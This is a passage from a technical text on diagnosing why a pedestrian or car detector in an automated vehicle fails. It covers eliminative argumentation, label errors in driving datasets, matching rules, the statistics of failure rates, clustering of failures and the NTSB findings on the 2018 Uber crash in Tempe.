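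A team might claim that a shortage of night scenes in the training set caused a group of misses, on the evidence that retraining with more night scenes recovered many of them. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, such as a count showing that the original set had plenty of night scenes. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the team tested the wrong version of the network. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, any extra images, even daytime ones, might have recovered as many misses.

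Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. *Eliminative Induction* (2013) examines the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. It identifies six specific doubts and treats four as removed. The other two are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and that the conditions of use may not have been typical. The paper writes the resulting confidence as 4|6. This is not a 67% probability that the claim is true, and it cannot be reduced like a fraction, because 2|3 would mean one remaining doubt instead of two.

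On this view, a successful test is valuable only if it removes a doubt. The 2012 report gives the example of a program with four blocks of code, any of which might contain an error that shows up every time the block runs. A successful test that runs three of the blocks removes three of the four doubts. The team would learn nothing about the fourth by running the same test again. Similarly, driving another thousand kilometres on dry roads would do little to show whether a detector's problems in rain come from the lens or the training set.

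Counting doubts treats a trivial doubt the same as a serious one. A team that has removed one of two serious doubts has a confidence of 1|2, which it could raise to 9|10 by listing and dismissing eight trivial ones. *Defeater Cards* warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues themselves put little weight on the total and more on the doubts that remain, and a diagnosis should do the same.

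The theory also needs some adaptation before it can identify causes. Goodenough and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of choosing among several hypotheses, such as which suspect robbed a bank, because a safety case starts with a single claim. Someone diagnosing a detector does face that problem, but can still use the theory by stating one suspected cause as the claim and treating the rival causes as doubts about it. However, finding one cause does not rule out the others, as evidence against one bank robbery suspect often would, because a poor camera and a poor training set can both contribute to a failure.

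A more basic objection is that elimination works only on the causes someone thought of. Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody will ever identify all the doubts, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. Their keypad argument includes the possibility of an unidentified design error as a separate doubt. They accept that at some point a team decides it has considered enough and moves on, but this leaves the decision to people who may want to finish the project. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge the concern that the human judgement behind safety cases is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. A team that specialises in training networks may well list many training problems and overlook the windscreen as a possible cause.

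### When elimination is valid

If the cause of a failure is A, B or C, and it is neither B nor C, then it must be A. This reasoning by elimination is valid, but its premises are hard to establish for a perception component.

The list of possible causes has to be complete. Suppose that an update to the camera software halved the image resolution at night without the team knowing. If they list the lens, the training set and the architecture, and rule out the first two, they will wrongly blame the architecture. A substitution test of the architecture is a safeguard because it does not depend on the list being complete. If replacing the architecture does not recover any of the lost performance, the team has ruled out every cause on the list and knows that something is missing from it. This is why step 5 requires a repair before the team accepts a cause, even if they have ruled out all the others.

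The test must also have been able to detect the effect. If the test set was filmed on dry nights, cleaning the lens will not recover any missed people, even if a wet lens is the main problem on the road. A small test set can hide a real effect in random variation, which statistical bounds can address. The team can check the test's sensitivity by introducing a known fault. If they smear the lens and the number of misses does not rise, the test is not sensitive to smears, and its earlier negative result is little evidence against a smeared lens as the cause.

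Finally, the causes must not mask each other. Suppose that 30 missed pedestrians are both badly blurred and dressed in a way that the training set never included. Sharpening the images alone recovers none of them because the network was not trained on such clothing, and adding training images of the clothing alone recovers none because the blur still hides it. A team that tests one cause at a time would therefore reject both, although together they explain all 30 misses. The team can discover this only by testing both changes together.

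### Ranking causes by variance

Engineers sometimes rank sources of uncertainty by how much of the variation in the output they account for. In variance-based sensitivity analysis, the standard measure for a source X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output, such as the miss rate on a drive, and E[Y | X] is its average when X has a particular value. A source with S = 0.6 accounts by itself for 60% of the variance.

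This measure differs from a substitution test because it depends on how much each factor varies between drives. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in dry weather and 16% in rain. If half the drives are rainy, the variance due to rain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12², or 0.0036. If a tenth are rainy, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.12², or about 0.0013. Rain's contribution drops by almost two thirds, although the detector performs the same as before in each condition. If the detector in every drive was trained on the same mislabelled data, that data contributes zero to the ranking, even if it causes most of the misses.

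Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, rank sources of uncertainty for a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In their scenario, a car travels at 60 km/h behind a cyclist on a country road, in rain and patches of fog, while a truck approaches in the other lane. Dempster-Shafer theory lets them assign evidence to groups of outcomes as well as single ones, as Gansch and Adee did with "car or pedestrian". The true probability then lies between a lower limit, called belief, and an upper limit, called plausibility (0.90 and 0.95 in Gansch and Adee's example).

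Patel and Jung then rank the sources in two ways. Rain intensity, lidar performance and surface type have a high impact when measured by the gap between plausibility and belief, while the scattering of the laser signal has a low one. Scattering and rain intensity rank highest when measured by the variance of belief and plausibility. The formula gives the variance for each source separately, not its share of a total, so it cannot show how much of the effect two sources have in common. This matters here because rain causes scattering. Patel and Jung acknowledge that their assignment of evidence is subjective and may introduce bias.

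Even an accurate ranking would not have identified the layer at fault. Patel and Jung recommend algorithms that adapt to the weather, noise reduction in the lidar data, and more training data from extreme weather. These remedies involve the model, the sensor signal and the dataset, so knowing that rain matters did not help choose between them. A variance ranking helps a team decide which conditions to investigate first, but to choose a remedy the team still has to make a substitution and count the failures.

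### A worked example

In this invented example, a detector misses 180 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians in night rain. The team lists four possible causes: wrong labels in the test set, poor images, too few night scenes in the training set, and an unsuitable network architecture.

The team checks the labels first. Reviewers examine all 1,000 without knowing which pedestrians the detector missed. They find 20 mistakes, all of them reflections or posters that an annotator had marked as people, and all 20 had been counted as misses. The team removes these 20 from both the misses and the total, which leaves 160 misses among 980 real pedestrians, or 16.3%.

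For the image test, the team had mounted a better camera with a clean lens beside the original during recording, so it can run the unchanged detector on better images of the same people. For the data test, it adds night scenes to the training set and retrains the same architecture. It then makes both changes together. In a separate test, it trains a new architecture on the original data.

| Change | Misses recovered | Misses left | Miss rate |
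|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 160 | 16.3% |
| Better images | 60 | 100 | 10.2% |
| Added night data | 70 | 90 | 9.2% |
| Better images and added night data | 120 | 40 | 4.1% |
| New architecture | 5 | 155 | 15.8% |

The uncertainty interval for the new architecture runs from 6 additional misses to 16 recoveries. It includes zero, so the 5 recoveries may be due to chance.

If the effects of better images and added data were independent, the two changes together would recover 60 + 70 = 130 people. They recover 120, which is 10 fewer. The simplest explanation is that 50 people need better images, 60 need the added data, and either change alone is enough for the other 10.

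The totals alone do not prove this. The same totals would result if 45 people needed only better images, 55 needed only the added data, 5 needed both, and either change was enough for another 15. Better images would then recover 45 + 15 = 60, added data 55 + 15 = 70, and both together 45 + 55 + 15 + 5 = 120. The figure of 10 is therefore a net overlap (15 − 5), which can conceal the masking described earlier. The team can settle the matter by recording which pedestrians each test recovers. These records would also show whether a change makes the detector miss people it previously found.

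To divide the 120 recoveries between the two causes, the team has to decide what to do with the overlap. If it credits the images first, they get 50 + 10 = 60 and the data gets the remaining 60. If it credits the data first, the data gets 70 and the images get 50. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to share the gains of cooperation among the players of a game, averages over all possible orders:

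- Better images: (60 + 50) / 2 = 55.
- Added night data: (70 + 60) / 2 = 65.

The shares add up to 120. For n causes, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the number of misses recovered by a set of changes S, and the sum covers every set that does not include cause i. The formula requires a result for every combination of changes, which means 4 results for two causes, 8 for three and 1,024 for ten, counting the unchanged system. Each result may require a new round of training, so teams can apply it only to a short list.

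Of the original 160 misses, the images' share is 55 (34%) and the data's share is 65 (41%), which leaves 40 (25%) unexplained. These shares are a fair summary for a report but a poor guide to what to buy. If the team has already added the night data, a better camera will detect 50 more people, not 55 or 60. If the miss rate must be at most 6%, the team needs both the camera and the night data.

Wrong labels account for only 20 of the 180 original misses. Neither the images nor the training data can be the whole cause, because substituting either one still leaves at least 90 misses. Changing this architecture while keeping the original images and data is unlikely to recover more than about 16 of the missed people.

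But the cause may still be in the model layer. The team tried only one alternative architecture and did not change the confidence threshold, the post-processing or the version of the network that runs on the car's processor. The new architecture may also help more when trained on more data. If it recovered 100 people when trained with the added night scenes, compared with 70 for the old architecture, its contribution in that setting would be 30, and the first test would have missed most of it. The team has results for five of the eight combinations of images, data and architecture, so it cannot yet calculate a Shapley share for the architecture.

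The 40 remaining misses could come from any of these untested parts of the model, from wrong labels in the training set, from people almost completely hidden by other objects, or from a cause nobody has listed. An even better camera or a larger set of night scenes might also recover some of them, since neither substitute was perfect. The team should examine each of the 40 before adding more causes to its list.

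The miss rate of 4.1% is provisional. The team measured it on the same 980 pedestrians whose misses it studied when choosing what to change, so it may be too low. The team has to fit the production version of the better camera, retrain the network and test the result on pedestrians from new drives in night rain. If the detector misses 7% of them, the team should report 7% in the safety case.

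## Checking that the shortfall is real and where it occurs

The reviewers in the worked example removed 20 wrong labels before the team looked for a cause. But they examined only the 1,000 pedestrians that annotators had marked, so they could not find anyone the annotators had overlooked. Suppose the footage also shows 50 unlabeled pedestrians, and the detector found 20 of them and missed 30. The test counts the 20 correct detections as false positives and ignores the 30 misses. The true miss rate is then (160 + 30) / (980 + 50), or 18.4%, instead of 16.3%.

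Besides the labels, the team needs to check the rule that decides whether a detection matches a label, which can itself create misses, and the test set, which can make a chance result look like a weakness if it is small or repetitive. Once the team knows the shortfall is real, it can find out in which conditions the failures occur.

### Errors in the test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller argued in 2021 that label errors are pervasive in machine-learning test sets and make benchmarks unreliable. Newer studies have measured the problem in driving data. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every possible object with a point and drew a box around it, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. Experts checked several hundred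 images from each dataset for objects that still had no label. The original Cityscapes labels missed 11.1% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 3.8%. For KITTI, the figures were 41.5% and 11.6%.

The KITTI figure needs some care. Its original annotators left certain regions unlabelled on purpose and marked them "don't care", but the experts counted every object in them. The numbers also depend heavily on which objects count, as this comparison of errors with the number of original labels shows:

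| Dataset | Objects counted | No label | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI | Clear, at least 40 pixels tall | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | All | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | Clear, at least 40 pixels tall | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the unlabeled objects in KITTI are therefore small or ambiguous. A team can largely ignore them if its detector only has to find large, nearby objects, but not if it must also detect distant pedestrians.

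Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 KITTI images, with 896 original pedestrian labels, for pedestrians alone in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Even after excluding "don't care" regions and anyone under 25 pixels tall, they found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly placed box. If badly placed boxes count as missing, the original labels lacked 18% of pedestrians under strict counting rules and 49% under loose ones.

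Some labels mark objects that no camera could show. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports 39 wrong labels in the KITTI test set it used, some of them for objects almost completely hidden from the camera. A person hidden behind a van may still be in danger, but the remedy is another sensor or a lower speed. The detector's score should not include the label for that person.

Correcting the labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, for six detectors. On KITTI, correcting the labels lowered the score of RT-DETR, which had been trained on the original labels, from 78.5 to 27.3. It raised the score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, from 29.2 to 39.4, moving it from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay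 largely stable across the datasets, but KITTI is clearly an exception. The detectors trained on KITTI may have learned to leave out what its annotators left out, which is an error in both the training and test labels.

Software can search for label errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that such methods overlooked up to 44% of the missing pedestrian labels, or 66% when very small people were included, mainly because the detectors had not proposed a box there. The methods are therefore least likely to find a person whom both the annotators and the detector missed, and without a label for that person, the detector's failure isn't counted. The team needs people to search a random sample of whole frames without seeing the detector's output.

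Quick corrections can also introduce errors. In the study, annotators who were asked only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred new ones. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing took more time but introduced far fewer.

### The matching rule

Most tests decide whether a detection matches a label by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a labelled pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 12 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 28 × 100 = 2,800 pixels and the total area is 5,200, so the IoU is 0.54. The detection counts as correct if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but at 0.7 the test records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

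The same pixel error lowers IoU more for small boxes. An error of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 for the pedestrian above, but only 0.43 for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide. A test with an IoU threshold of 0.5 will then count distant people as missed, even if the detector places a box on nearly all of them.

Benchmarks use different rules for counting a detection as correct. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes, another driving dataset, uses the distance between the centres of the boxes. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used an IoU of 0.5 on both datasets. They acknowledge that some distant boxes they counted as wrong would have been correct under the nuScenes rule, but they did not measure how many.

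A simple check is to score the same detections under several matching rules. If most of the misses disappear when the required IoU drops from 0.5 to 0.1, either the detector found the people but its boxes have the wrong position or size, or the labelled boxes are misplaced. The rule in the safety case should be based on the accuracy the vehicle needs. If the planner only uses the boxes to determine whether someone is in its lane, a box that ends at the knees is accurate enough.

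### How much data a failure rate needs

A measured rate is an estimate, and the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of independent tests. For the 160 misses among 980 pedestrians, p is 16.3% and the interval runs from 14.0% to 18.6%. All of it lies far above the 6% limit that the example considered, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall.

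The formula fails when the test finds no failures, because p is then zero and so is the width of the interval. The team can ask instead how many successes in a row it would take to rule out a failure rate of α. If the true rate were α, n independent tests would all succeed with probability (1 − α)^n. For this to be no more than a chosen error probability δ, the number of tests has to be at least

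n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 independent tests without a failure. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 tests. With one failure, the 1% limit requires 473.

Video frames are rarely independent tests, because the glare or branch that hides a stop sign in one frame is usually still there in the next. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has a labelled frame every half second, so about 40 frames show mostly the same people in similar light. Survey statisticians correct for such groups by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 40 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, 600 frames from 15 scenes provide about as much information as 29 independent frames.

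Even whole scenes may be related. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous drive, so they share the vehicle, the day and the weather. Dividing frames at random between training and test sets also puts nearly identical frames in both, which ISO/PAS 8800 lists as a lack of independence.

### Testing a target in a new condition

Counting recordings instead of frames can change the result. Patel and Jung asked whether a detector that meets a target in one condition, such as clear weather, also meets it in another, such as rain. Their detector combines four PointPillars networks, which find cars in lidar data and differ only in their random starting points for training. It reports a car if at least three networks agree on a box. Two indicators measure how uncertain each detection is. The spatial indicator rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the existence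 indicator rises as their average confidence falls. The detector rejects any detection whose indicator is above a threshold.

The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts in a frame, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung say a safety argument also needs a target for missed objects.

To select a threshold, they start with the strictest candidate and loosen it step by step, as long as the data show, at an error probability of 5%, that the share of wrong detections stays within the limit. They then use the threshold unchanged in the other condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share there. The test has three possible outcomes:

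- Applicable: the whole interval is within the limit, which is evidence that the detector meets the target in the new condition.
- Not applicable: the whole interval is above the limit, which is evidence that it does not.
- Not determined: the limit falls inside the interval, so the data support neither conclusion.

If even the strictest candidate fails in the original condition, the team has no threshold to transfer.

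Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and nuScenes. They trained a separate detector for each dataset. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, as well as exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, and repeated each test with five random splits of the data.

Counted in frames, 168 of 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold from nuScenes was "not applicable" on KITTI in all five divisions, and no transfer into rain had that outcome. At the 10% limit, transfers into rain and into far distance were "not applicable" for at least one indicator in at least four of the five divisions. Neither dataset had enough frames to select a threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

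Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can always avoid false detections by rejecting nearly everything, so meeting the limit means little without also knowing the share of real cars that reach the planner.

The study also shows why the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common summary measure, can miss the problem. AUROC measures how well an indicator separates correct detections from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

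| Transfer and indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted at the threshold for the 10% limit rose from 9% to 17%. There were more wrong detections before the threshold was applied, and they were distributed differently across the frames. On KITTI, the indicator separated correct from wrong detections better than on the other dataset, but its values were lower, so the same threshold accepted more wrong detections.

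When recorded sequences were counted, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were definite, and all five were "applicable", on nuScenes at the 10% limit. There was no longer evidence that thresholds had failed in rain, at far distance or on KITTI, or that any had met a target limit. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, about half of the 299 needed just to select a threshold at the 1% limit. Each part of the data had only 9 to 12 rain scenes. By the formula above, with the 2.5% error probability that Patel and Jung allow for this side of the test, ten rain scenes without a false detection would rule out only rates above about 31%.

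Patel and Jung treat the sequence as the correct unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. The failures they found by counting frames suggest where to record more data, especially since the same transfers failed when they kept whole sequences together and still counted frames. These failures do not establish how the detectors perform in rain, and the rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. The safety case should keep "not determined" as a separate result, for example by using subjective logic, which gives missing evidence its own number.

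### Breaking a miss rate down by condition

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, divide a failure rate among conditions with the law of total probability:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition j) × P(condition j)

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover every case, so one of them is a "nominal" condition for whatever the others leave out. Suppose the team in the worked example divides its 980 pedestrians by distance:

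| Distance | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 700 | 56 | 8.0% | 5.7 points |
| Beyond 30 m | 280 | 104 | 37.1% | 10.6 points |
| All | 980 | 160 | 16.3% | 16.3 points |

People beyond 30 metres are 29% of the total but 65% of the misses, so the team should look there first. The table doesn't show whether the camera, the training set or the network is responsible.

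Salay and colleagues apply the formula to a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software loses the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and the interruption in braking must last another five frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. On KITTI, PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues use the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11.0%. At these rates, the calculated chance of 14 or more misses is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones.

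Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. Their contribution is large because there are only 67 crowded frames, which makes the upper bound on the miss rate high. A team that mistook this for a weakness in the detector might redesign it, when it should first record more crowded scenes. The usual approximation also gives too low a bound with only three misses, and an exact binomial calculation raises it from 11% to about 15%.

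The calculation also treats misses as independent from frame to frame, which Salay and colleagues concede is wrong for unusual cars.

### False alarms among many subsets

A team can divide a test set by distance, weather, clothing, posture and dozens of other features. Suppose it tests 40 subsets in which the detector is no worse than elsewhere, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. An engineer who reports only the worst subset will probably describe a weakness that doesn't exist.

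One solution is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of tests, as Patel and Jung advise for a safety argument that relies on several outcomes. The number of tests has to include those on subsets that the team looked at and dropped. With 40 tests, 5% becomes 0.125%, and the number of failure-free trials needed for a 1% limit rises only from 299 to 666. Another solution is to search for weak subsets in one half of the recordings and confirm them in the other half, without splitting any recording between the two.

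### Clusters of failures

A breakdown by condition works only for conditions that someone has thought of and labelled. Clustering instead groups the failure images by similarity, and engineers then work out what each group has in common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) presents several such methods, developed with the automotive supplier IEE.

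One of them, HUDD, groups images by how the network processed them. For each failure, it starts from the wrong output and works backwards to calculate how much every neuron contributed:

R(i) = Σ [ z(i, l) / Σ z(k, l) ] × R(l)

Here R(l) is the relevance of neuron l in the next layer, and z(i, l) is neuron i's contribution to neuron l. The outer sum covers every neuron l that i feeds into, and the inner sum covers every neuron k that feeds into l. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2 from it. A layer's relevance values form a heatmap. HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failure images, merges the most similar images into clusters, and keeps the layer that gives the best clusters. Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster instead of all the failures.

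Another method, SAFE, doesn't need access to the network's internals because it extracts features from the images with a separate, ready-made network. SEDE uses a simulator to generate images like those in a cluster, then derives a rule from the simulator's settings. For example, the rule might be that the network fails when a driver's head is turned by more than 50 degrees.

Fahmy evaluated the methods on seven automotive networks, for tasks such as detecting drowsy drivers, traffic signs and children left in cars. He also compared 100 combinations of techniques on failures he had created deliberately, for example with poor lighting, so that he knew which images belonged together. Some combinations exceeded 90% purity (the extent to which a cluster contains only one type of failure), and some exceeded 90% coverage (the share of failure types that appear in a cluster). These results show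 that clustering can recover a condition that many failures share, but not whether it can identify the layer at fault.

Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but that name is too strong because the images alone may not reveal the root cause. In an example from his thesis, a network labels most female doctors as nurses, and engineers notice that the doctors in the failed images have long hair. Long hair triggers the failure, but the root cause is the shortage of female doctors in the training set. To find that cause, the engineers have to examine the training set, which the clustering did not cover.

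Clusters of failures also lack a comparison with successes. If 80% of the people in a cluster carry umbrellas, this suggests that umbrellas confuse the detector only if they were less common among the people it found that night. If 80% of those people also carried umbrellas, the figure may simply reflect the rain. One cluster can mix causes, since a dirty lens and a moving camera both blur an image. A single cause, such as a shortage of night scenes, can also produce several clusters.

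The team can still learn more from a substitution test by counting the recovered misses in each cluster separately. If better images recover 25 of 30 missed people in one cluster and 2 of 30 in another, the two groups probably need different repairs, which the combined total of 27 out of 60 would not show.

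## Tests of the input layer

A team that knows its detector misses more people in the rain still has to find out whether the input is the cause. The developers may have set the component the wrong task, the vehicle may have been outside its operational design domain (ODD), or the sensors may have delivered too little information. It makes sense to check these in that order, because the first two checks need only documents and driving logs, and a better camera can't correct a wrongly specified task.

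### Was the task defined correctly?

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe a hypothetical case in which an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The ODD includes pedestrians and parked vehicles, but the developers never specified that hidden areas may contain a pedestrian. The vehicle therefore follows its lane too fast to brake in time. The pedestrian in the hidden area is the triggering condition, and the missing specification of such areas is a specification insufficiency.

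An ordinary test would not reveal this gap. If annotators label only the people they can see, a detector that finds all of them has a miss rate of zero, and the vehicle may still hit someone. Nolte and colleagues find the gap by first analysing how the vehicle should behave, without assuming a neural network or any other technology. They propose adding hidden areas to the vehicle's model of the world and requiring the vehicle to respond to road users who may be in them. If the vehicle uses machine learning, the dataset must also contain labelled hidden areas. An engineer who examined only the dataset would notice the missing labels and might call this a data problem, although the annotators had followed their instructions.

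A quick check for a gap in the requirements is to ask whether a component that met every written requirement would have prevented the failure. If not, the requirements have to change, whatever else is wrong.

This is harder to answer for a real crash. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system had classified her and where it expected her to go:

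| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
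| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing. When it finally predicted a collision, its design suppressed braking for one second. Uber had chosen this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact.

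As Fortune (2019) reported, the NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, because its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and operator training covered such crossings.

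But the specification gap does not fully explain the wrong prediction. According to the NTSB, the system could have predicted a mid-block crossing from the woman's movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. A perfect classifier might therefore have prevented the crash even with the same specification. After the crash, Uber added the missing goal, kept the position history when a classification changed, and altered the braking rules. Because Uber made all three changes, the improved system does not show how much each flaw had contributed to the crash.

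The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. This finding is compatible with a specification gap, because the board was explaining why a woman died, and an attentive operator might have saved her. An engineer repairing the software needs to know why it predicted her path wrongly.

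### Was the vehicle within its intended scope?

Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural routes, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was on a mapped route, travelling at no more than 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting, so it was within this operational design domain (ODD). That rules out use outside the ODD as an explanation, but it does not show that the ODD was sensible. Uber had allowed night driving on a route where people sometimes crossed mid-block, with software that did not account for this.

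A team can use driving logs to check which of a set of failures happened outside the ODD. Suppose a detector misses 90 of 600 pedestrians, or 15%, and its ODD excludes heavy rain. According to the logs, 100 of the 600 pedestrians, including 50 of those it missed, appeared in heavy rain. Within the ODD, the detector therefore missed 40 of 500, or 8%. More training is not the obvious remedy for the other 50 misses, because the vehicle should not have been driving itself in heavy rain. The team has to find out why it did not stop or hand over control. In Uber's vehicles, the software prevented anyone from starting the automated system off the mapped route, but the operators had to judge the weather themselves.

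### Did the sensors deliver enough information?

At Tempe, the system reported no sensor failures, and the lidar kept detecting an object until the collision. The car was a little under 50 metres from the woman when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking force could build up, but within those limits the car could stop in about 42 metres. It could have avoided her if the system had predicted her path correctly at that moment. The sensors had therefore detected her in time, although this does not prove that their data was good enough to identify her as a person.

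Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran the closest thing to a comparison with a second system. It recreated the crash on a closed course, using a motorised dummy that pushed a bicycle. A standard car of the same model, with Volvo's own emergency braking, either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had switched Volvo's system off in its car to avoid possible radar interference. The test shows that a production car could detect an obstacle like this. But Volvo's sensors, software and braking rules all differed from Uber's, so the test does not show which of these made the difference.

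A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the input. The detector, the people and the labels stay the same, so the team can compare two results for each person.

### The same scene with and without rain

A simulator can replay a scene with every person and car in the same place and only the rain switched off. In this invented example, a team does this for 500 pedestrians:

| | Found in rain | Missed in rain |
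|---|---|---|
| Found when dry | 410 | 65 |
| Missed when dry | 10 | 15 |

The detector misses 80 people in the rain and 25 when it is dry. McNemar's test compares these results using only the 75 people who were missed in one condition but not the other. If rain made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to be missed in either condition, so an average of 37.5 would be missed only in the rain, with a standard deviation of √75/2, or about 4.3. The actual number is 65, more than six standard deviations higher.

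Rain therefore causes misses in the simulator. The detector missed 15 people both times, so rain was not necessary for those misses. Both conclusions would be harder to draw from unpaired recordings, because rainy drives also differ from dry ones in traffic and daylight.

However, the simulator may show falling drops and wet roads but leave out water on the lens and spray from other cars. The detector may also be failing because people put up umbrellas and hoods in the rain, and the test would miss this cause if simulated pedestrians dress the same in all weather. If a paired test shows no effect, it therefore rules out only the kind of rain that the simulator can draw.

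Simulated images may also be unfamiliar to the detector in any weather. Gerber and colleagues applied YOLOv3, a detector trained on a public set of photographs, to images from the CARLA driving simulator, and some of its errors may come from the artificial look of the images. This mattered little for their study, which was not about the detector's quality, but a team looking for causes should first compare the detector's performance on dry simulated scenes and dry real ones. If it does much worse on the simulated ones, the results in simulated rain are hard to interpret.

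### A second sensor and controlled degradation

With a better camera mounted next to the original, the team can test in real rain, but the two images match less exactly. If the cameras take their pictures 50 milliseconds apart, a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in between. An obstacle may also block the original camera's view but not the better camera's. The team can measure these effects by adding a copy of the original camera in the same condition. If the system detects 60 previously missed people with the better camera and 15 with the copy, about 45 of the 60 detections are due to the better image.

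Radar or lidar cannot directly replace a camera, because a network trained on images cannot process their data. Either sensor can confirm that something was there, which helps to rule out a wrong label, and show how far away it was. But a clear radar echo does not show that the camera image was too poor for the network to detect a person, because the person may be clearly visible in the image and the network may have missed them for another reason.

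The team can also take images in which the detector finds people and degrade them one property at a time. Suppose the detector misses 5% of these people when contrast is reduced to 40% of the original, and 45% when it is reduced to 20%. If nearly all the people the detector missed on the road had more than 40% of normal contrast, low contrast alone can explain few of those misses.

A passed test rules out only the tested property at the tested strength. Rain lowers contrast, blurs outlines and adds reflections at the same time, and a detector that copes with each effect separately may fail when they are combined. The team should therefore also test combinations of these effects. A failed test can mislead too, because a detector may fail on artificial noise that was absent from its training data, even if the person is still easy to see.

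### What people can see in the image

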